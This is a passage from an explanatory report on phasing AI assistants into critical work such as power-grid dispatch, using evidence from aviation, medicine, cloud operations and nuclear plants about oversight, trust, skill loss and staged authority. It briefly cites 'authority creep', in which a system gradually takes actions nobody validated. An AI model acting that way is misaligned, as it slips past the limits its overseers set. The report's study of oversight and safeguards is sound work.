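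People left to themselves don't necessarily concentrate their checks this way. The Decoder reports that among businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models, 87% of an agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Perhaps complex tasks have more steps and people prefer to inspect the result. That would be reasonable for a compiler, which they can test before using it, but a dispatcher can't test an emergency switching order on the real grid first.

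Deciding in advance what to check is also hard. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote beforehand stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than either approving each action or having a model review each one. Approval did not work well either, since a person had explicitly allowed most of the actions that went too far.

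A grid company should be able to write better rules than someone using a new coding agent. Its engineers already know which switching orders could cut off customers or endanger a field crew, and they can test a rule against years of recorded orders before relying on it.

### The ironies of automation

Careful checking is of little use if the dispatcher can no longer recognize a good answer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this can happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the work they understand and leave the operator the rest, which includes noticing when the automation has failed and taking over. That is the hardest part of the job, and doing the ordinary work by hand used to prepare operators for it.

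Skill and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both fade without use. Operators can lose track of the plant's current state even faster. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time to prepare.

She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. Automation that rarely needs an operator to step in may therefore require the most spending on training, because operators get almost no practice on the job.

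Some routine work prepares dispatchers for emergencies much better than other routine work. Typing that a line is back in service teaches them very little, but trying out remedies in the simulator shows them how power shifts when a line opens, which they need to know when one fails. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment suggests why this matters. Their 56 students dealt with faults by hand, then with one of three aids or none, then by hand again. All three aids diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the third carried them out once the student agreed.

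Students improved at diagnosis by hand about as much with the aids as without them. They also got better at stabilising the system by hand, except for those whose aid had done it for them. The students were beginners, so this is stronger evidence that people miss out on learning than that experts lose what they already know. A new dispatcher who needs months to learn an unfamiliar grid could miss out in the same way.

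Marot and colleagues recommend starting with tasks of "low added value". A task that adds little to the day's operation can still teach dispatchers a lot, so a company should ask what they learn from each task before handing it over. Rerunning a simulation with a fresh forecast looks safe to automate as long as dispatchers still study the result. They would learn much less if the assistant chose which remedies to test.

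### Doctors working without the AI they are used to

The best-known field evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done, also without AI, in the three months after.

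Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it for some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. Counting those with AI, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. A group of similar centres that never introduced the system would have helped rule this out, but the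 study didn't have one.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but become less attentive when the highlights were missing, just as a driver used to a parking sensor might look around less in a car without one. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away for a few weeks. If detection returned to its old level within days, the doctors had probably just got out of the habit of looking so carefully.

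Either explanation would worry a grid company, because the harm didn't depend on the AI making a mistake. The doctors did worse when it was switched off, and a dispatcher would be in the same position if the assistant went down during a cyberattack or a blackout.

### Scheduling manual work

Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, with simulator practice where that isn't feasible. A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy gives this some support. They used the flight simulator again and had some participants take over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle. Before that, all the participants were poor at catching the automatic monitor's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught significantly more than those who hadn't. Manual work may therefore help people supervise automation, as well as work without it.

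Frequent switching between manual and automated work doesn't appear to do any harm. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between doing a task by hand and leaving it to automation, ten minutes at a time. They found no lasting drop in performance when people took the task back. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short to forget much. No experiment described here shows that an hour of manual work a week keeps a skill alive for years.

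Regular manual practice takes little time. If the assistant saves a dispatcher 60 minutes per shift, doing its work by hand in one shift out of ten loses an average of six minutes per shift. The manual work should fall in quiet hours, when it also gives the dispatcher something useful to do. It should consist mostly of tasks that build skill, because an hour of typing log entries would satisfy a rule about manual work without preparing anyone for an emergency.

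Testing remedies for a likely overload would be a better use of that hour. The dispatcher can choose one before looking at the assistant's recommendation, then run both in the simulator to see which works better and why. A company could begin with one such hour a week, time how long dispatchers take to solve practice emergencies without the assistant, and add hours if those times get longer.

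## Assistants introduced in emergencies first

A grid company could also reverse RTE's order, using the assistant in emergencies and leaving routine work to people. Much of an assistant's value may come from emergencies, since preventing one blackout could be worth more than years of faster data entry. Dispatchers would keep their everyday skills because they would still use them. Real emergencies are too rare to prove much about the assistant, but engineers can test a narrow emergency function thousands of times in simulation.

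The US Air Force took this approach with the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so it intervenes on very few flights.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a tight turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system of that name. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

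Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system contains no machine learning. They describe it as a monitor that engineers fully understand, used to check the pilot, a controller whose workings engineers don't fully understand.

Earlier systems only gave warnings. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain why that wasn't enough. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms lower trust. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore let it act, under three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and then it can't protect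 them.

To find out how late the system should act, the designers used flights in which pilots headed towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these flights, the designers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time the system has to start an automatic recovery. It runs from the moment when pilots would stop finding a recovery annoying to the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground.

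Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory's testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2% under the conditions tested. Test pilots could collect so many cases because they could create the emergency at will by pointing the aircraft at the ground.

Even so, the system took a long time to reach ordinary pilots. It worked fully in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on an analysis of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it couldn't give accident rates. His own figures helped revive the programme, and the first F-16 squadrons received the system in 2014.

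Lockheed Martin says the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since then. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s.

Counting a save partly means judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, a fighter with a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. There is little doubt about some of the F-16 saves, however,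 because the pilot was unconscious.

### How pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a set of slides by military researchers, reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system at first. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a study that followed F-16 pilots' trust for three years after the system entered service.

| Year of study | Survey replies | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Trust |
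|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never felt the system take over. Most of them must have learned to trust it without the frequent use that the RTE proposal relies on. Lyons credits much of this trust to well-known saves, above all one in 2016, when a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor watched the jet dive and radioed him to recover. When it did recover, the instructor didn't know at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. The cockpit display recording settled the question, and the video spread among pilots.

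Dispatchers rarely get such clear evidence. Replaying a prevented blackout in a simulator would probably persuade them less than watching a real jet pull out of a dive.

Changes other than the saves may also have contributed to the rise in trust. The researchers passed their results to the engineers, who improved the system, and instructors added it to the pilots' training. The number of survey replies also fell by almost half, so some of the rise could reflect who kept answering.

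Pilots also practised with a related function called PARS, which lets them trigger an automatic recovery themselves. Lyons reports that this made them familiar with the manoeuvre and increased their trust in Auto GCAS. So the F-16 programme did include repeated low-stakes experience, as the RTE researchers recommend. But pilots practised the manoeuvre they would need in an emergency, whereas a dispatcher who checks log entries learns little about emergency switching.

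#### Nuisance activations

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. In the first year of the later study, some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off.

That was too pessimistic, because trust rose even though the system made many errors early on. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots kept a healthy scepticism in the first year and attributed faults to hardware problems. Errors seem to damage trust less when they have an understandable cause, as in the experiments with camouflaged soldiers.

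Nuisance activations probably still outnumber saves by a wide margin. A member of a test squadron told the website Fighter Sweep that his unit had three nuisance activations in 1,000 flying hours. Twelve saves in 12 years among roughly 600 aircraft is one save per 600 aircraft-years. If each aircraft flies 250 hours a year (an invented figure), there is one save every 150,000 hours. At the test squadron's rate, there would be 450 nuisance activations in that time. The real ratio may be much lower, because test squadrons fly unusual manoeuvres and engineers have since worked on the problem. But any emergency system has a similar problem, because true emergencies are so rare.

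#### Effects on ordinary flying

Pilots with Auto GCAS still fly the aircraft by hand, so they don't lose practice the way the students with automated repairs did. But Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who were sure the system would save them might take more risks. They were also cautious about the chevrons, two arrows on the pilot's display that move together as a recovery approaches. These make the system predictable, but they also show pilots how much room is left before a recovery.

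By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, or diving to fire at ground targets. This could make strafing safer or encourage pilots to dive lower. Recordings of how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons could show which is happening, but surveys of trust can't.

### Who decides in an emergency

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so an early test team let them override the automatic recovery at any time. The NASA engineer Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said that an override of just 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The tests changed the team's view of unlimited override. The system now in service has an override function, but it starts a recovery without the pilot's permission.

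The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners only gives advice. It detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

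Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes the sequence:

1. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so.
2. TCAS told the same crew to climb, and told the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, and the controller repeated the instruction seven seconds after their advisory.
4. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. They ignored that advisory too.

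TCAS had given the two crews complementary advice, so it could reliably keep them apart only if both followed it. But the rules didn't make that clear. Aviation Safety Network lists the investigators' finding that the regulations and manuals were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that under American rules pilots were to follow TCAS over a controller, while the international rules did not address such conflicts.

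There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Albright puts the distance between them at 35 feet.

UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Yet Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found in radar recordings from core European airspace that pilots often didn't fly advisories correctly. The controllers' federation IFATCA reports that some pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the one advised, and calls for more training because advisories are rare.

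Introducing an assistant only for emergencies leaves everyday skills alone, but it also gives people hardly any practice in responding to the assistant. Auto GCAS partly avoids this problem by flying the recovery itself. An assistant that recommends emergency switching would be more like TCAS, and the dispatcher might receive a conflicting instruction from a supervisor or a neighbouring control room. The company needs to decide beforehand whose instruction takes priority. It shouldn't simply copy the TCAS rule, which gives precedence to a system with a single narrow purpose.

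### Grid agents that warn the operator

RTE has also tried working from the difficult cases. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports a competition in which software agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn an operator when they might fail. This reverses the roles in the F-16, where the person does the ordinary work and the machine takes over when the person can't cope.

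Each agent operated a power grid through 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. About once a day, an opponent built into the simulation disconnected a power line for several hours. The agent could reroute power or change production. If it predicted that its actions might not work, it could send an alarm naming one of three regions of the grid.

Marot and colleagues limited the alarms with an "attention budget", a simple model of how much an operator can attend to. Each alarm uses 1 point, and the budget recovers by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent can therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait about 16 hours before sending another.

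The scoring worked as follows:

- A week without a blackout earned 100 points, however many alarms the agent had sent.
- A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points.
- A blackout after a valid alarm earned up to 100 points, depending on the time and region. The alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes ahead, and 35 minutes was ideal.

For an alarm *t* minutes before the blackout, the published scores fit the formula

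100 × (1 − ((*t* − 35) / 25)²) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores don't match that version.) An alarm 40 minutes ahead therefore earns 96 points if it names the right region and 64 if it doesn't. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts. The runner-up also kept the grid running in 16 weeks and sent a valid alarm before four of its eight blackouts. Judging by the scores, eight of those nine alarms named the wrong region, so a dispatcher would have known a blackout was coming but started looking in the wrong place.

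False alarms were also common. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, for eight blackouts. Some of the extra alarms may have pointed to real danger that the agent then dealt with. But an agent lost no points for a needless alarm unless it later ran out of budget, so the scoring was much more lenient about needless alarms than F-16 pilots were about nuisance activations.

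The winner was more sparing with alarms than the runner-up because it looked further ahead. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none of them would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload and lacked the budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. Most missed warnings came when a line went down and the grid collapsed soon afterwards, leaving the operator less time than the scoring required.

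A further test suggests that an agent's failures become harder to predict as it becomes more capable. Marot and colleagues added a simple rule for sending alarms to two agents, one that never acted and one that searched for remedies. Over 24 simulated months, the rule gave successful warnings in 14 cases for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. When they improved the rule by simulating the loss of lines in advance, these rose to 21 and 13. An overload is a good predictor of failure for a passive agent, but a capable agent may fix it and fail later for a more complicated reason.

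No dispatcher received any of these alarms. The budget and the 35 minutes were assumptions about what an operator needs, so the competition tested whether agents could meet those assumed needs but didn't test whether people would trust the agents. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents weren't yet trustworthy enough.

The division of labour is also risky. After watching a capable agent handle everything for weeks, an operator may have 35 minutes to solve a problem the agent could not, which is the position Bainbridge described.

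### Comparing the two orders directly

Soh's team found that trust carries over more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. This gives some support to starting with hard tasks, but the team didn't compare the two orders. Biswas's group varied the order of its three jobs, but none was an emergency, and the AI's accuracy differed between jobs.

A fair comparison would give two groups of trained dispatchers the same assistant and the same simulated cases. One group would start with routine work and the other with emergencies, then they would swap. The assistant should be equally accurate on both kinds of task. Otherwise, the group that started with emergencies might distrust the assistant only because they had seen more errors early on.

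Both groups would then handle new simulated emergencies in which some of the assistant's recommendations are wrong. This would show which order leaves dispatchers better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers should repeat the test some months later, because the group that finished with emergencies would have practiced them more recently.

### Where starting with emergencies makes sense

Auto GCAS had several advantages that most grid assistants lack. The table compares Auto GCAS with an assistant that recommends emergency switching and with a simple program that blocks dangerous switching orders.

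| | Auto GCAS | Switching assistant | Program that blocks orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | One manoeuvre | Thousands of possible actions | Allow or block an order |
| Trigger | A predicted crash | Often a matter of judgement | A line would exceed its limit |
| Realistic testing | Yes, including real flights | Only as good as the simulator and its scenarios | Fairly easy, since the rule is simple |
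| Time for human judgement | Almost none | Minutes, sometimes an hour | Little needed |

The switching assistant does especially badly on the first row. Even the small grid in RTE's competition allowed more than 70,000 separate actions, not counting changes in production. Engineers can't test such an assistant as thoroughly as a system that only levels the wings and pulls up. Dispatchers also usually have at least a few minutes to think, so there is less reason to let software act without them.

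The blocking program is a better candidate. Hobbs and Li call this kind of safeguard run time assurance, and consider it the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term. A grid company could introduce the program before giving an assistant any routine work. The program could also be a nuisance when a dispatcher needs to overload a line briefly to prevent something worse, so it should allow a deliberate override. Dispatchers could get used to it in the training simulator by giving dangerous orders on purpose, much as pilots practised automatic recoveries at a safe height.

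## Moving from routine to critical tasks in practice

A company also has to decide how much the assistant may do by itself, whether it starts with routine work or with emergencies. Companies usually raise the assistant's authority in stages, using the evidence from each stage to decide on the next. Microsoft has done this with frequent, simple faults in its cloud network. No grid operator seems to have published a comparable record of an assistant moving from routine work to emergencies, so much of the guidance for that move must come from other fields.

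### Four stages of authority

At first, the assistant runs silently. It receives the same data as the dispatcher and records what it would do, but the dispatcher doesn't see its answer. Engineers can then compare its answer with what the dispatcher did, knowing that neither influenced the other. When the two differ, engineers still have to find out which was better, usually by trying both in a simulator. Silent running also can't test a series of actions, because once the dispatcher has rerouted the power, the situation that the assistant's first step would have created never occurs.

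Next, the assistant recommends a remedy and the dispatcher decides whether to use it. The company can now see how dispatchers respond to the advice, including when it is wrong. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the assistant is right, because they may just be following its suggestion. The company can keep some independent evidence by hiding the advice in a random tenth of non-urgent cases until the dispatcher has made a choice. Too much advice, or too much bad advice, can lead people to ignore all of it. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) calls this recommendation fatigue.

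In the third stage, the assistant carries out an action, such as a switching order, once the dispatcher approves it. This tests execution as well as planning. The main danger is that people approve everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues, who propose reliability profiles for banks' AI agents, would look for this in the approval log. If reviewers never take time over a proposal, edit it or refuse it, the assistant is in effect working alone, even if its settings require approval.

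Finally, the assistant acts alone within limits. The company can now observe the results of the assistant's actions, but fewer people are looking for mistakes, so an error without obvious effects may go unnoticed for months. Malik also warns of authority creep, in which a system gradually starts taking actions that nobody has validated. Software that blocks such actions is a better safeguard than a written policy.

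Each stage gives the assistant more authority, but the danger doesn't always rise with it. Hsu and colleagues argue that a system that acts alone and has a tested way to fail safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to step in.

Silent running is especially useful for emergencies because no one can act on a bad recommendation. An assistant whose only live task is drafting log entries can also run silently during every emergency from its first day. With four emergencies a year, the record will grow slowly, but the routine phase will produce at least some evidence of how the assistant performs in them.

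### Widening the tasks or the authority

A company can widen an assistant's tasks by giving it a new kind of work, or widen its authority by letting it do more of the same work by itself. Hsu and colleagues record an agent's autonomy separately from the actions it may take. They rank those actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that can only read data, even if it works unsupervised, is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click.

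The table shows how much of an assistant's record remains useful after each kind of change.

| Change | Example | What the old record still supports |
|---|---|---|
| New task, same authority | From drafting log entries to drafting outage notices | How carefully dispatchers check drafts, but not how accurate the notices are |
| Same task, more authority | From drafting log entries to filing them alone | How accurate the entries are, but not how soon anyone notices a wrong one |
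| New task and more authority | From drafting log entries to switching lines alone | Very little |

It seems wise to make one change at a time. If a company makes two changes at once and errors increase, it will struggle to tell which change caused the increase.

### Faults in Microsoft's cloud network

Malik works in the networking group of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and describes an 18-month project there. The network had over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Common kinds of incident took 10.2 hours to resolve on average. The team spent three months standardising its existing rules for automatic repairs, four months introducing an AI that recommended fixes, five months getting it to act independently, and six months widening its coverage.

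Malik advises teams to "start with the boring problems", for much the same reasons as the RTE researchers. Frequent, simple incidents supply plenty of data, errors do little harm, and people can soon see an improvement. Malik warns that teams starting with rare, complex incidents tend to produce impressive demonstrations with limited practical value.

The AI handled 12 types of incident alone at first and 47 six months later. It resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human help, in an average of five minutes. Malik reports that its actions caused no incidents in the two most severe categories, and that on-call engineers got back 40% of their time for other work.

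This is the operator's own account, and there was no control group. The team also standardised its rules and spent three months restructuring its monitoring data, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the AI.

The system also handled only selected incidents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a companion paper (Malik, 2026), explains that one part of the system first assesses whether the system can handle an incident, and passes unfamiliar or low-confidence cases to people. Malik doesn't say how many incidents qualified. If 1,000 of the 3,000 daily incidents did, the system would have resolved 966 of them, or about 32% of all incidents.

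The comparison of times is also biased in the AI's favor, because the five-minute figure covers only incidents that the AI resolved by itself. This bias probably can't explain a 122-fold difference, though some of the original 10.2 hours may have been spent waiting for an engineer.

The project expanded from 12 types of incident to 47, but Malik says that rare and new failures still need people. The project therefore supports starting with routine work, but gives no evidence that success at it prepares an assistant, or the people using it, for emergencies.

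### What independent action required

While the AI only advised, 94% of its recommendations were accurate, but this wasn't enough for the company to let it act. At 1,000 incidents a day, 60 recommendations would be wrong, and until then people had been there to catch such errors. According to Malik, getting approval took extensive demonstrations, gradual increases in authority and a detailed safety analysis.

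The companion paper describes the safeguards around the AI:

- Before acting, the system works out which services and customers would suffer if the action failed. If the possible damage is above a set limit, it blocks the action and calls a person.
- Fixed checks examine every plan that a language model has written. For critical decisions, several separate runs of the model must agree.
- The system saves a device's settings before changing them. Afterwards, it compares the result with the one stated in the plan, and restores the old settings if the check fails.

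So the team made wrong actions less likely to go ahead, limited their damage and made them easy to undo, rather than waiting for nearly perfect recommendations. Suppose 6% of plans are wrong, the checks stop nine out of ten of those, and the system undoes nine out of ten of the rest. Then only 6% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06% of plans are wrong, go ahead and aren't undone. The success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which may be too optimistic.

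Being able to undo an action would help less on a power grid. Malik reports that the system acted unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, without any effect on customers. At 1,000 incidents a day, that could still mean dozens of needless repairs. A network with enough spare equipment can handle them without disruption, but opening the wrong power line may overload neighbouring lines before anyone can close it again.

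Malik considers trust the hardest barrier and thinks one visible failure can undo months of building it, but reports no measurements of trust. Much of this trust is the organisation's willingness to grant the assistant authority, which can differ from what the engineers on shift believe about it. Malik also says engineers worry about losing skills, but reports no test of this.

### How air traffic controllers judge colleagues and tools

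Air traffic controllers rely much more on personal experience when they decide whom and what to trust. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed work in two British operations rooms and training in simulators, and talked to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college.

Trainee controllers practise in simulators, then train with live traffic. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a later paper from the project, explains that controllers must qualify, or "validate", for the particular block of airspace they will control, so a good record in one block doesn't entitle them to run another. To stay validated, they must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic.

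Colleagues place a basic level of trust in a controller who has validated, and then adjust it. A controller works more formally with someone who has only recently validated, making every intention explicit, but may use shortcuts and unspoken agreements with a familiar, experienced colleague to get aircraft through faster. Similarly, an assistant could pass a formal test and dispatchers might still need to work with it more cautiously for a time.

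Controllers judge their tools in similar detail. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool predicted for a climbing aircraft were not real, so controllers had to learn which warnings to ignore. Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but knew from experience where to be careful. Controllers share such knowledge with their shift team, and they are trained never to rely on a tool alone.

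Procter and Rouncefield call the pattern of a tool's strong and weak areas its "trust contours". They conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful as long as people know where it is weak. On this view, an assistant's 94% accuracy matters less than whether dispatchers can tell which 6% is wrong.

That seems right for the tools these controllers know, though the studies didn't measure how often controllers dismissed real warnings. An assistant based on a language model may be harder to learn, because it can fail on one case after handling several similar ones, and an update could suddenly change where it is weak.

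Companies can teach people some of an assistant's weaknesses in advance. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people, nearly all regular video game players, flew simulated surveillance missions with an AI-controlled aircraft. One group first read a six-page description of the AI, and another flew a practice round with it. Both developed sophisticated strategies sooner than a third group, which received only basic instructions. The group that read the description was fastest, but then played too cautiously to get high scores. The group that practised experimented more but felt they understood the AI less well.

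Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration. The AI in their game followed simple rules, so a six-page document could describe it far more completely than it could describe a language model. Dispatchers would probably need more structured practice, including some deliberate failures.

### What aviation regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 cooperates or collaborates with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA wrote guidance for the first two levels before proposing to extend it to the third. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still listed that extension as a proposal.

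These levels describe a tool's authority, so a Level 1 tool might help a pilot with a weather summary or an engine fire. EASA considers the task separately, through what it calls a risk-based approach. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal is partly meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular fields of aviation.

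The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also recommends an incremental approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, starting with experience in lower-risk uses. The roadmap treats AI that keeps learning in service separately from AI whose training has ended. This distinction matters for staged introductions because, as a system keeps changing, its past performance becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform next.

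Guidance on human factors for the FAA's systems followed in 2025. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among works that warn that controllers could lose skills if they only supervise an AI. They suggest that controllers rotate between roles and keep controlling traffic themselves.

### A nuclear plant that began with document search

Diablo Canyon, a California nuclear power plant, has followed an approach much like the one RTE's researchers recommend. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), installed an AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon in late 2024. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes a staged plan in which the first users searched only public regulatory documents, and more staff would later be able to search and summarise the plant's own procedures and reports. A PG&E vice president estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours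 a year searching for documents.

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, considered the search tool low-risk because workers could go back to their old methods if it failed to find something. But they would do so only if they noticed the failure, and a search that finds nine of the ten relevant procedures may look successful. The tool's summaries can also be wrong, although they don't alter the original documents.

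Lauderdale planned to add other "non-risky activities" one by one as trust grew. Utility Dive reports that executives at the plant and the company thought the tool might eventually be used more directly in nuclear operations. Tamara Kneese, of the research organisation Data & Society, doubted that its use would stop at one kind of task.

The range of tasks has since widened. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the company launched a related product for American nuclear plants in August 2026, after a six-month pilot. One assistant answers questions from industry documents, and another finds relevant operating experience. A third, still in development, is for troubleshooting, which is closer to operating decisions than document search. A pilot is planned for later in 2026.

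The launch report gives no error rates or measured time savings, so the case shows that companies widen an assistant's tasks in this order, but not that staff trust it for good reasons.

### Conditions for promotion and demotion

In Microsoft's network, the AI gains authority only if it performs well enough on several measures for a minimum period. The companion paper lists these measures as the share of incidents resolved correctly, the time taken, the share of unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the system undoes its own work, and how often people overrule it. If the AI fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically loses authority for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds.

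These measures describe the assistant's performance. Before it advises on critical tasks, a company also needs to know whether dispatchers make fewer serious errors with the advice than without it. Let

- *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong,
- *m* the chance of a serious error by the dispatcher when the advice is wrong,
- *u* the chance of a serious error when the advice is right, and
- *b* the chance of a serious error without an assistant.

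The advice reduces serious errors if

*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *u* < *b*.

The company can estimate *p* from silent running and simulated cases. It needs simulator drills that include some deliberately wrong recommendations to estimate *m* and *u*. It can estimate *b* from drills without the assistant. All four numbers may differ between classes of task, so each class needs its own record and decision.

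Hsu and colleagues suggest planting errors in live work too, and blocking any that reviewers approve. That seems reasonable for log entries. For switching orders, the simulator is safer, since a planted error in live work could distract a dispatcher from a real problem.

Dispatchers also need outcome feedback. Before anyone carries out a recommendation, the assistant can record the power flows it expects ten minutes later. The dispatcher can then compare the expected flows with the real ones. This comparison won't show whether another remedy would have been better, so engineers should also replay a sample of cases in the simulator.

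Malik's triggers for demotion all depend on failures or on people overruling the system. When the model changes, a company should act before either happens. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void earlier evidence, changes that require some new tests, and changes that make no difference. A new language model voids the earlier evidence unless the company can show otherwise, while a new colour for the approval button probably makes no difference.

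### An illustration: from outage logs to overloaded lines

A real project at California's grid operator, CAISO, resembles the first step of this illustration. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes Genie, an AI platform that reads requests to take equipment out of service, flags discrepancies and finds similar past outages. CAISO's operators tested Genie's four parts separately before anyone combined them. CAISO also planned to measure how long reviews took without Genie, as a baseline.

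GovTech reports that CAISO, rather than the supplier, would set the criteria for success, but CAISO was still working them out during testing. Setting them beforehand is better because nobody can then fit them to the results. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026) describes a supplier-sponsored conference session in February 2026 that still presented Genie as under development, and the description gives no results.

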